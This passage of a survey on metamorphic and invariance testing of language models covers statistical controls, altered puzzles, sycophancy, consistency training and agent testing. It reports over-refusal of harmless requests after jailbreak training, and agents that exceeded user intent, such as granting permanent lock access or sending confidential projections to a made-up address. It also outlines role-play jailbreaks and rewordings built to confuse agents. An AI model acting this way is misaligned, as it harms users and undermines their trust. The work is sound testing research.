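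Nor does persistence separate real faults from false alarms. In the sample that people had checked, 21% of the real faults failed in all ten runs, and so did 23% of the false alarms. The types of false alarm behaved very differently:

- When the transformation had changed the input too much or too little, 46% failed in all ten runs. The faulty follow-up input was the same each time, so repeating the test could not correct it.
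- When the comparison was at fault, between 0% and 11% failed in all ten runs, depending on the type of error. A new pair of replies often happened to be similar enough to pass.

Repeating a test is a reasonable way to filter out comparison errors, but it does little about bad paraphrases, which someone has to catch by reading the inputs. A tester who keeps only violations that appear in every run will also discard most real faults.

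How much random variation matters depends on what the tester wants to know. If the input relation and the comparison are valid, at least one of two mismatched outputs is unacceptable, whatever caused the difference. An email with the wrong day is a bad output even if the model would have got the day right on another try. Cho and colleagues are therefore right that randomness does little harm when the goal is to find bad outputs. But if the tester wants to show that a model understands one wording of a request and not another, the 10% control rate is a serious problem, because a violation that would have occurred without the change in wording is not evidence that the model failed to understand it.

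### Statistical metamorphic testing

In 2007, Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer proposed *statistical metamorphic testing* for programs whose outputs vary at random. The tester runs the program many times on both the source input and the follow-up input, then compares the two sets of outputs with a significance test. Guderlei and Mayer's example was a randomized program that computes the inverse of the normal distribution function.

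Yoo, in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, applied the method to a program that uses random search to choose which features to put in the next release of a piece of software without exceeding a budget. The order in which the features are listed shouldn't matter, much as the order of independent constraints shouldn't matter in a prompt. The test has four steps:

1. Shuffle the list of features to make the follow-up input.
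2. Run the program N times on the original list and N times on the shuffled one.
3. Test the hypothesis that the two sets of solutions have the same average score.
4. If the test rejects the hypothesis, report a likely fault. Otherwise, the program passes.

Yoo tried this on 96 altered copies of the program, 10 of which behaved exactly like the original, and found it could be effective against certain kinds of fault. Yoo also warns that a faulty program may pass with one problem and fail with another, so running a single problem many times is not enough.

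The same precaution applies to language models. For the email request, the tester could count how many replies name Friday as the new day. If 9 out of 10 replies to the original do and 6 out of 10 replies to the rewording do, chance could easily explain the difference (*p* ≈ 0.30). If the counts were 90 and 60 out of 100, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, so a pass after ten runs may only mean that the tester ran too few.

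Even 100 runs would show only that one rewording affected one request. To make a general claim about rewording, the tester needs many requests and must count each one as a single observation, however many times the model answered it.

### Control runs for both wordings

Without a checker for individual replies, testers have to rely on how often two replies disagree. They usually correct for random variation by subtracting the control rate, which is how often two replies to the original request disagree, from the violation rate. This works well if the rewording doesn't change how much replies vary at random, but it can mislead otherwise.

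Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability *p* for the original wording and *q* for the new one. The violation rate is then

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the violation rate is 26%. But the control rate for the original wording alone is 32%, so subtracting it gives −6 points, as if rewording had made the model more consistent with itself than it is when nothing changes. The remedy is to run the new wording twice as well, which gives a control rate of 18%, and subtract the average of the two control rates. The algebra then becomes very simple:

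p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)]/2 = (p − q)².

What remains is the square of the difference between the two probabilities. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the wording makes no difference:

| Right answers, original wording | Right answers, new wording | Violation rate | Average control rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 80% | 90% | 26% | 25% | 1 point |
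| 90% | 60% | 42% | 33% | 9 points |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

In the first row, half of all tests are violations although the wording has no effect. In the second, the wording changes the model's success rate by 10 points, but the violation rate is barely higher than in the controls. Violation rates are good for detecting requests where a new wording completely reverses the answer, but poor for detecting smaller shifts. If the tester has a checker or a label, directly comparing the success rates for the two wordings is much more sensitive.

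For the same reason, a small average excess can hide a large effect. On a task with two possible answers, an excess of 7 points could mean that the new wording reverses the answer to 7% of the requests and has no effect on the rest. It could also mean that the new wording shifts the probability of each answer by about 26 points on every request, since 0.26² is about 0.07. The LLMorph averages are consistent with either pattern, and distinguishing them requires running each request several times in each wording.

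A sound test therefore starts with pairs of requests that people have confirmed ask for the same thing. The tester submits both wordings several times with the settings that users will have. It is best to mix the runs instead of running all the originals first because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the provider of a commercial model may change its weights, moderation rules or supporting systems without notice. If that happens partway through the test, mixing the runs spreads the effect over both wordings.

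Next, the tester calculates the excess for each request and averages the results. To judge whether the average could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the labels "original" and "reworded" among the replies to each request, recalculate the average, and repeat this many times. If the real average is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the wording probably matters. A tester who tries all 36 LLMorph relations this way should expect about two to look significant at the 5% level even if none has any effect.

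Smaller differences in violation rates take more requests to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% and a 17% violation rate, a tester needs about 370 separate requests in each group. LLMorph used far larger samples, so random error in the averages can't explain the gap between its control runs and its paraphrase tests.

### Passing ten prompts in a row

Chance also lowers any score that requires a model to succeed several times. GPT-5's reliable@10 of 78.4% on IFEval++ is above the 66% that independent failures would produce (0.959¹⁰), because its failures cluster in certain cases. If GPT-5 had passed either all or none of the versions of each case, its score would have stayed at 95.9%.

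A simple model gives almost the same result as GPT-5 without any sensitivity to wording. Suppose that GPT-5 always passes 73% of the cases and has an 85% chance of passing each prompt in the other 27%. Its average pass rate is then 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.85 = 96%, and its reliable@10 is

0.73 + 0.27 × 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 78%.

This doesn't show that GPT-5 works like that, only that its score can't rule it out.

In an appendix, Dong and colleagues report the control that is needed, for four other models. They submitted each original prompt ten times and counted the cases in which the model passed every time:

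| Model | One try | Ten tries if independent | Same prompt ten times | Ten different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 43.9% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 26.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 20.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 4.3% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

All four models did much better than they would have if their failures were independent, so their failures cluster too. For the three Qwen models, repeating the same prompt accounts for more than half of the fall from the first column to the last. For Llama, it accounts for 6.5 points of the 21.1-point fall. The rest of the fall isn't all due to rewording, because six of the ten prompts add or change a requirement.

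The two ten-try scores don't cleanly separate random noise from sensitivity to nuance, although Dong and colleagues describe them as measuring these separately. They repeated the original prompts at a temperature of 1, which makes a model choose its words partly at random. For the ten different prompts, they used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token. The repeated-prompt control therefore contains more randomness than the test with different prompts, and may overstate the role of chance in that test.

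Greedy decoding can still produce false alarms. It makes a model return nearly the same reply each time it gets the same prompt, so a control that repeats the prompt would show almost no variation. But when two continuations are almost equally likely, any small change to the prompt can change which one the model picks, even if the change has no bearing on what the user wants. A harmless edit, such as an extra space, is a better control. If it changes the result as often as a paraphrase does, the failures come from borderline cases and not from the new wording.

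## Relations that require the output to change

Control runs can remove the effect of chance from an invariance test, but they can't stop a model from passing by ignoring the request. Suppose a model replies "Happy to help!" to everything. Then for any two requests,

f(r₁) = f(r₂) = "Happy to help!"

and every invariance relation holds. The violation rate is 0%, and so is the control rate. To catch such a model, a tester also needs change relations, in which a small edit alters the intent and the reply has to change with it.

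### Small edits that change the request

Suppose the original request is "Write a friendly email of at most 80 words telling my team that Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday." Here are three edits:

| Edit | New wording | What the new email must do | Could one email serve both requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "not" | "has not moved to Friday" | Say that the meeting is still on Thursday | No |
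| Change the recipient | "telling my clients" | Suit people outside the company | Perhaps, if it opens with "Hi everyone" |
| Change the limit | "at most 30 words" | Stay within 30 words | Yes, if it has 30 words or fewer |

If A(i) and A(i′) are the sets of acceptable replies before and after the edit, a test can require different replies only if the sets have no member in common:

A(i) ∩ A(i′) = ∅.

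If no reply can satisfy both requests, two identical replies prove that at least one is wrong. Adding "not" meets this condition, but the new word limit doesn't, because the same 25-word email satisfies both requests. The tester can change the limit to "at least 100 words", so that no email satisfies both, or use a checker to count the words in the second email.

The comparison also has to detect the change. Two emails that differ mainly by the word "not" probably have very similar embeddings, so a tool like LLMorph, which relies on embedding similarity, would probably report a violation even if both emails were correct.

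Combining a harmless rewording with the "not" edit gives four possible results:

| | Reply changes when "not" is added | Reply stays the same when "not" is added |
|---|---|---|
| **Reply stays equivalent after a harmless rewording** | The model may be following this part of the request | The model overlooks "not", or gives everyone the same reply |
| **Reply changes after a harmless rewording** | The model reacts to any edit, or replies at random | The model reacts to the wording but overlooks "not" |

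A model can pass both tests (the top-left result) and still get the day wrong. If it always mixed up the two days, it would write "Thursday" for both wordings of the original request and "Friday" when the meeting hadn't moved. Only a checker or a person reading the emails would catch the error.

Reporting results for both paraphrases and changes in meaning makes a constant reply easy to spot. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that score how well a caption fits an image. The invariance error is the average change in the score when the caption is paraphrased. The positive rate is how often the true caption scores higher than one with the wrong object, colour or number. A model that gave every caption the same score would have an invariance error of 0, but its positive rate would also be 0, compared with about 50% for guessing.

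### Directional relations and contrast sets

A change relation can also specify the direction of the change, as CheckList's directional tests do, which makes it harder to pass by luck. A program that returns random sentiment scores will nearly always give two different scores, but it will move the score in the right direction only about half the time.

Equivalence is the most common output relation in Cho and colleagues' catalogue, followed by difference. In their experiments, two relations that require a difference, adding a negation and substituting antonyms, each had a violation rate of 27%, compared with 18% on average. Removing keywords, which should also change the output, had a rate of 39%. A directional relation in which emphatic adverbs should strengthen the sentiment had a rate of 14%.

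A negation doesn't always change the right answer, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean that models neglect changes in meaning. If a premise leaves open whether a man is performing, "neutral" is the correct label for both "the man is performing" and "the man is not performing". The right answer also stays the same when the negation is in a part of the text that is irrelevant to the question. Cho and colleagues count such cases as false alarms.

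An older approach avoids this problem by giving every edited input its own correct answer. Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). A *contrast set* is any sample of labelled inputs within a small distance of one original input, the pivot. A model has *contrast consistency* on the set only if it gets every member right. A contrast set for the email request could contain the three edits above, each with its own checker. The model that mixes up the days would fail, and so would the constant reply. However, someone has to supply the answers, which metamorphic testing was meant to avoid.

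### The trade-off between invariance and sensitivity

Research on image classifiers showed that making a model more invariant can make it less sensitive to changes that should alter its output. The usual adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that the classifier's prediction changes, even though the image still shows the same thing. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the opposite failure, in which a small alteration changes what the image shows but the prediction stays the same. They found that defences against the first kind of failure made classifiers more prone to the second.

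Some of the classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues attacked had a mathematical guarantee that no alteration below a certain size would change the prediction. The researchers found alterations below that size that people judged to change the correct label. Because the prediction stayed the same, the classifier had to be wrong on at least one of the two images.

Requests have the same problem if a developer measures closeness by the number of changed words. Adding "not" changes one word, while a harmless paraphrase may change ten, so a model that treated all requests within ten words of each other as the same would ignore "not". A developer could in principle avoid the trade-off by requiring invariance only between requests that share an intent, but some pairs will be mismatched, like the misleading paraphrase of a list-editing task in Wang and Zhu's study. A model trained on such pairs would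 learn to overlook real differences.

### Answering the familiar version of a puzzle

Altered puzzles are a good source of change relations because the original answer is easy to recognise when a model wrongly repeats it. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made minimal edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that each had an obvious answer. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. With these numbers, the chameleons can never all end up the same colour. Changing the number of purple chameleons to 15 makes it possible, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

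Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, did something similar with 30 riddles. In a well-known one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and still leaves on Friday, because his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick to find. The researchers asked nine models each question ten times, without extended reasoning, and also tested 100 people:

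| Test | Who answered | Original, correct | Altered, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| Puzzles | o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| Riddles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Riddles | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Riddles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Riddles | Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Riddles | People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

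People who saw the same question usually answered it literally. This weakens a possible defence of the models based on Grice, that "How is this possible?" suggests something needs explaining, so a listener could reasonably look for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues also accepted trick answers that made logical sense, so they didn't penalise a model merely for being inventive.

Memorization explains the errors better. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version.

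Malek and colleagues tested the same explanation by retelling 64 of the altered puzzles in a new setting with the same logic. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. All nine models did better on the retold versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66% and o3 from 75% to 80%. The models could therefore do at least some of the reasoning they had failed to do when the wording was familiar. Another study from June 2026, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, changed the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors in a game show, so that switching was no longer the right answer. Several models still recommended switching.

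It is less clear whether longer reasoning helps. In the study by Malek and colleagues, the reasoning models did better on altered puzzles than most other models. But *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which a reasoning model identified the new condition and then gave reasons to disregard it. In an altered version of the rabbit problem behind the Fibonacci numbers, the rabbits were "permanently infertile", so their number should have stayed the same. One model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and gave the usual growing sequence.

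Jang and colleagues also measured accuracy on altered competition problems, counting only answers in which the model had recognised the new condition. The reasoning model QwQ-32B got 49% of these right, and Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't reason at length, got 59%. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the comparison is uncertain. The rabbit example is still useful to testers because it shows that a model can take in what the user wrote and then act on something else.

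### Edits to programming tasks

Puzzles are unusual requests, but similar failures occur in programming. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited 50 LeetCode problems and tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They ran the generated programs on the original problems' tests, so a program that passed had solved the old task. They treat failure on these tests as evidence that the model had adapted to the edit. When the edit reversed a key word, such as changing "max" to "min", only 54% of the programs failed.

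The true share may be lower, because some programs may fail from bugs. The models had failed about 8% to 15% of the problems before any edits. The prompt also kept the function's original name. If a function named "max" is described as returning the minimum, the user may have made a mistake, and the old solution is a defensible guess. When the researchers replaced the name with a neutral word, the share of programs that still solved the old task fell from 46% to 34%, and the 34% is better evidence that models overlook edits.

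The same study gradually deleted words from the descriptions. Models still solved the original problem about 85% of the time, apparently by recognising it from the function's name. Once most of a description is missing, the user may want something other than the original problem solved, and it would often be better for the model to ask. An invariance test would still count the unchanged answer as robust. INTENTEST also includes underspecified requests.

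### How current models do

Newer models make these errors too, though probably less often. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to sort the wrong answers that 18 models gave on *Humanity's First Exam*. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. Those errors make up less than 1% of all the answers, but few of the questions were altered puzzles, so this figure is a poor estimate of how often a model would fail on one. The 18 models also range from GPT-6.2 Astra to much weaker ones.

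The exam's 18 question families on reasoning and language show roughly where the strongest models stand. The chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each was 88.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 83.7% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 83.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. People make the same kind of error. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about a treaty connected with an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

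### Training models to be consistent

A developer who finds many violations may want to train them away. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines *consistency training* as any procedure that pushes a model towards similar outputs for related inputs, without labelled answers. The quantity to minimise is

L = E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))],

where x is a prompt, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of changing it, d measures how far apart the results are, and E is the average. If the model always says "Happy to help!", the distance is always zero and so is L. The formula alone therefore can't distinguish the ideal model from the useless one.

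Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, avoid this by fixing one side of the comparison before training starts. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. One way to test for it is an invariance relation, which requires that adding the user's opinion to a factual question not change the answer. The relation applies only when the opinion is irrelevant to the task. If the user asks for an email and adds "I prefer a formal style", the email should change.

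The main method, which James Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, works as follows:

1. Ask the model a plain multiple-choice question and save its answer.
2. Add a user's preference for a wrong option, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. Train the model to give its saved answer to the version with the opinion.

Irpan and colleagues also tried training the model's internal activations instead of its answers. Over the final part of the prompt, which is the same in both versions, they minimised the average of

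‖h(with opinion) − h₀(plain)‖²,

where h stands for the activations of the model during training and h₀ for those of the original model.

They tested both methods on MMLU questions, with a wrong answer suggested by the user. "Resists" is how often the model avoided that answer, and "accuracy" is its score on the unmodified questions:

| Model | Resists, before | Resists, trained on answers | Resists, trained on activations | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, trained on answers | Accuracy, trained on activations |
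|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The Gemma models became much less sycophantic, mostly without losing accuracy. Gemini had less room to improve. Training on its answers helped a little, but training on its activations had no clear effect on sycophancy and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

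### Where consistency training cost responsiveness

The same researchers used these methods against *jailbreaks*, in which someone disguises a harmful request, for instance as role play, so the model will answer it. For training, they kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when disguised. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on its own refusals cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%.

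The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. The share of these requests that Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% in one set and from 89.5% to 77.9% in another. Gemma 3 27B's rate fell less, from 97.1% to 89.4% on the first set, and stayed at 93.0% on the second. The sets contain only 105 and 86 requests, but Gemini's drop on the first is too large to be due to chance.

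The training data probably explains much of this. Every saved reply was a refusal, so a model that refused everything would have fitted the data perfectly. In the sycophancy experiments, the saved answers varied by question, so a constant reply would have fitted them badly. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the unnecessary refusals. They also say that they chose the training settings using a score that combined safety and helpfulness, and that some other settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

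Training on activations caused fewer refusals on the first harmless set, and Gemini still answered 95.2% of that set. However, 52.2% of the attacks succeeded. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) later added two methods that work on other internal parts of a model and applied consistency training to four more problems, including users who grow hostile over a long conversation.

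### Consistency or intent

Consistency training can make a model repeat its mistakes. If the model gets a plain question wrong, step 3 teaches it to keep that wrong answer whatever the user suggests. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger with unsafe replies, so they trained only on requests that the model had handled safely. A test of the sycophancy relation also records a violation when a model corrects a wrong answer after the user suggests the right one, even though the user is better off.

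Nor do the sycophancy results show what the trained models learned. In training, the user always preferred a wrong option. A model could do well by answering each question on its merits, by ignoring whatever the user adds, or by avoiding any option the user mentions. *Held-out relations*, which the developer keeps out of training, could tell these apart. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4 (C) 6":

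| What the user adds | Right response | Answers on the merits | Ignores additions | Avoids suggested options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it's A." | Still B | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "I think it's B." | Still B | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| "Sorry, I meant 2 + 3." | Change to A | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| "Explain it to a child." | B, with a simple explanation | Passes | Fails | Passes |

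Only the first row resembles the training data. The unmodified MMLU questions can't distinguish between these possibilities because they contain no additions from the user. Irpan and colleagues warn that training may have left their models "ignoring too much information", and say their tests for this were not exhaustive.

The held-out relations should involve kinds of edit that the model has not trained on. New wordings of a familiar edit are too easy a test, which was also a weakness of the fine-tuning on IFEval++. For example, if a developer trains a model to resist wrong opinions about facts, useful tests would include edits that correct the question, add new evidence, or state a preference about style.

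The developer should run these tests before and after training. Suppose training cuts violations of the sycophancy relation from 30% to 10%, but the share of users' corrections that the model acts on also falls, from 95% to 70%. The model has become more consistent partly by responding less to what users say. If it instead still acts on 95% of corrections and handles new evidence and preferences as well as before, the developer has better reason to think it has learned which additions matter.

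## Coverage: which requests and which transformations have been tested

A developer who wants to hold some kinds of edit back from training has to know which kinds exist and which ones existing tests already use. Anyone who reads a test result needs the same information, because a model that passes 10,000 paraphrase tests on email requests may never have been tested on a correction, a missing detail or a question about a database. Software testers call the share of a system that their tests have exercised *coverage*, and they can measure it precisely for conventional programs.

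### Why code coverage doesn't help

Testers usually measure coverage as the share of a program's lines that run during testing. If a shop's program gives a discount to customers over 65 and every customer in the tests is younger, the line that calculates the discount never runs, and the coverage report shows the gap. Line coverage can't show such gaps for a language model, because typing "hello" could run nearly every line of its code. The code performs much the same multiplications and additions for an email as for a proof, and the differences in behaviour come from billions of numerical weights.

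There are three other things that tests of a language model can cover:

| What the tests might cover | What the tester asks | In a set of 10,000 paraphrased email requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Which tasks, requirements and circumstances do the tests include? | Only emails, with every detail supplied |
| Transformations | Which kinds of edit do they make? | Only paraphrases, so no changes of tone, order or meaning |
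| Model behaviour | Which responses or internal activity do they bring about? | The model may never ask a question or decline |

*Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats the relations and the source inputs as the two essential components of the method, so a thorough set of tests needs variety in both. Researchers who test neural networks began by measuring model behaviour, because this did not require deciding what users might ask.

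### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage*. A neuron is a unit in the network that outputs a number for each input, and it counts as active if that number exceeds a threshold *t*. If N is the set of all neurons and T is the set of test inputs, then

coverage = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|.

Suppose a test input brings four of a network's six neurons above 0 but only one above 0.75. Coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, all 10,000 test images in a standard set of handwritten digits activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which seemed to leave many neurons for new tests to activate.

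Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising neuron coverage helps tests find more faults. They generated 2,095 sets of altered images for eight models that classified pictures or steered cars. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of faults found, and 33 showed a negative one. The altered images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher. The researchers warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, though they don't call it useless.

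In *Antidote or Placebo?* (October 2026), Ren, Song and colleagues reported a similar study of language models, from BERT to Llama 2. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly and made small edits, such as misspelling a word. Some edits left the model's answer unchanged and others made it wrong. In metamorphic terms, the first kind are invariance tests that pass and the second are violations, so a useful coverage measure should rise more for the violations.

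The coverage measures barely distinguished harmful edits from harmless ones. One measure tracks how many neurons go outside the range of values seen in training. In models built like Llama 2, it rose by 21.6 percentage points when the researchers added the harmless edits and by 22.1 when they added the harmful ones. Averaged over all the measures and models, the difference was about 0.3 points. The measures reflected variety much better, rising in 30 of 33 set-ups as the mix of categories became more balanced. Some could not rise because the original 5,000 inputs had already activated every neuron in BERT at the lowest threshold.

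A newer measure, NLC, is based on how the neurons in a layer vary together. In the same study, its value for Llama 2 fell from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177 when the researchers added harmful edits, even though extra tests cannot undo earlier coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* criticises NLC for such decreases and for depending on the order of the tests.

Some recent coverage measures use directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for safety testing, designed so that near-duplicate prompts add no coverage. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses the coverage of learned internal features to make synthetic data more diverse. Either idea could help a tester choose varied source requests, but not paraphrases, because a good paraphrase is a near-duplicate in meaning and would add no coverage.

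### Covering the parts of a request

A tester can also measure coverage against the text of the request. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that a language model writes from a description. One description in the paper has three requirements: average the whole numbers from *n* to *m*; round the result and convert it to binary; and return −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. If the model omits the third requirement, the program has no code for it. Tests of the other two can then reach 100% code coverage even though nobody has tested the third.

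To detect such gaps automatically, Tambon and colleagues split the description into requirements and measure how improbable a test is according to a language model. They then force the model's attention towards one requirement, Rᵢ, and measure again. The test T covers Rᵢ if

H(T | description, with Rᵢ emphasised) − H(T | description) < τ,

where H is the improbability and τ is zero or a negative threshold. In other words, the test should look more likely once the model concentrates on the requirement it checks. *Prompt coverage* is the share of requirements that at least one test covers. Tests generated to raise prompt coverage revealed 49% of the faults on one benchmark and 57% on another, compared with 18% and 24% for tests generated to raise code coverage.

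These tests check programs, but a tester can apply the same idea to replies without special tools, by listing the requirements in a request. The email request specifies a day, a recipient, a word limit and a tone. If every change relation alters only the day, a model that always writes to the team in the same friendly voice will pass, no matter who the email is for. The list shows that the other requirements are untested, but it omits those the user left unstated, such as visas and weather warnings for the trip to China.

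### Partitioning what users ask of a tool

Testers can count coverage more exactly for agents that call software tools, because each tool function accepts a fixed list of parameters. INTENTEST, which Feng and colleagues have since renamed TAI3, starts from that list. One of its examples is a smart lock with a GrantGuestAccess function, whose parameters include the guests, the start time, the end time and whether the access is permanent.

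For each parameter, a language model divides what a user might say into valid, invalid and underspecified cases. The agent should carry out a valid request, reject an invalid one or warn the user, and ask for whatever an underspecified one lacks. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini failed in all three categories:

| Category | What the user wanted | What the agent should do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
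| Valid | One hour's access for Tom from 10 a.m. the next day | Grant it | Used the date 29 February 2022, which doesn't exist |
| Invalid | Access every week, which the lock doesn't support | Refuse or warn | Granted permanent access |
| Underspecified | Access "tomorrow", with no times | Ask for the times | Granted access for the whole day |

The language model then splits each category into classes of input that the agent should treat alike. For a payment date, an ordinary date and 29 February in a leap year are separate valid classes, 30 February is invalid, and a missing date is underspecified. INTENTEST writes one plain request, the seed task, for every class of every parameter, so the seed tasks cover the whole list by construction. Each one then goes through four steps:

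1. A language model rewords the seed task in ways meant to confuse the agent without changing the intent. It draws on up to three strategies that have worked before on the same type of parameter.
2. A language model compares each rewording with the original intent and discards any that change it.
3. A small model ranks the remaining ones by how likely they are to cause an error.
4. The agent attempts the highest-ranked ones, and INTENTEST checks its actions against the intent. If a new strategy caused an error, INTENTEST stores it for later use.

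The ranking saves time, since agents in one benchmark took between 4.9 and 26 seconds per action. If *u′* is the reworded task and I₁, I₂, … are the tokens that spell out the original intent, the score is

score(u′) = Σᵢ log P(Iᵢ | u′, I₁, …, Iᵢ₋₁),

where the small model, phi4-mini, supplies the probabilities. A low score means that the small model would probably not reconstruct the intent from the new wording, and the lowest scores go first.

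Suppose four tokens express what Tom needs, and the small model gives each a probability of 0.9 given the seed task. The score is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.42. One rewording is "Let Tom in for an hour tomorrow, starting an hour after my nine o'clock call begins." If the probability of the token for 10 a.m. falls to 0.1, the score drops to about −2.62, and this rewording moves up the queue. The test is fair because finding the start time only requires adding an hour to nine o'clock.

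### What INTENTEST found

Feng and colleagues tried INTENTEST on 80 tool functions with 233 parameters, from finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. Their main measure is the share of classes in which the agent made at least one error within five attempts. The baseline also rewords each task repeatedly, reflecting on why the last version failed to confuse the agent, but has no ranking or stored strategies. A separate comparison added these parts one at a time:

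| Method | Valid | Invalid | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.6% | 56.7% | 58.4% |
| Baseline with stored strategies | 58.3% | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| Baseline with ranking | 60.8% | 61.2% | 59.9% |
| INTENTEST | 63.5% | 62.4% | 64.3% |

The gain over the baseline varied across the five domains and three models. It was 0.7 percentage points for valid office tasks with a Qwen model and 19.5 percentage points for valid finance tasks with GPT-4o-mini, where the rate rose from 41.5% to 61.0%.

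These percentages are much higher than the agents' ordinary error rates would be. If an agent fails each attempt independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in five is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which reaches 60% when *p* is about 17%. The baselines also don't include running the plain seed task five times, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with the rewording. The nonexistent date, for example, looks like an error that any wording could produce.

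The clearest failures came from two agents built for everyday use, which the researchers tested by hand. A user asked one of them to reply to the latest unread emails. Instead, it replied to an email that was already open and read, and told the sender that the user had decided to stay with the company. Another user asked an email assistant to find the third-quarter financial projections and reply to Sarah with them, noting that they were confidential. The assistant wrote a new email and sent it to an address it had made up. Both requests were easy to understand, so the agents almost certainly failed to do what the users wanted.

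The "invalid" category is less reliable because the categories describe what the tool accepts, which is not always a good guide to what the user wants. In an example about paying bills, a payment date written as 06/15/2025 is invalid because the tool requires 2025-06-15. But the user's intent is clear, and a good agent would convert the date and pay the bill. It would then fail a test that requires a refusal.

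### When the ranking selects unclear requests

The ranking has a more serious weakness. A small model may fail to reconstruct an intent because the model is weak or because the new wording no longer conveys the intent, and the score is low in both cases. Compare two rewordings of the request for Tom:

- "Let Tom in for an hour tomorrow, starting an hour after my nine o'clock call begins."
- "Let Tom in for an hour tomorrow, after my nine o'clock call."

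The first wording requires some arithmetic. The second doesn't say when the call ends, so the agent should ask. Both would probably get low scores, and INTENTEST would send both to the agent ahead of plainer wordings. If the expected result for the second is still access from 10 to 11 a.m., an agent that sensibly asks for the end time will trigger a false alarm. In INTENTEST's terms, the second rewording has turned a valid request into an underspecified one.

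The filter in step 2 should catch this, but it has an easier task than the agent because it sees the original intent and only has to decide whether the rewording preserves it. A lenient filter could accept "after my nine o'clock call" because it is consistent with 10 a.m., while the agent has to work out the time from the rewording alone.

Some of the stored strategies suggest that this happens in practice. One replaces a clear choice of travel class with "vague terms that imply higher comfort". A request for a more comfortable seat could mean premium economy, business or first class, so booking any of them without asking is risky. Another uses words like "important" and "urgent" to mislead the agent about a task's priority. The instructions to the rewording model require that a person could recover the intent "after careful reasoning", but the researchers don't report testing this with people.

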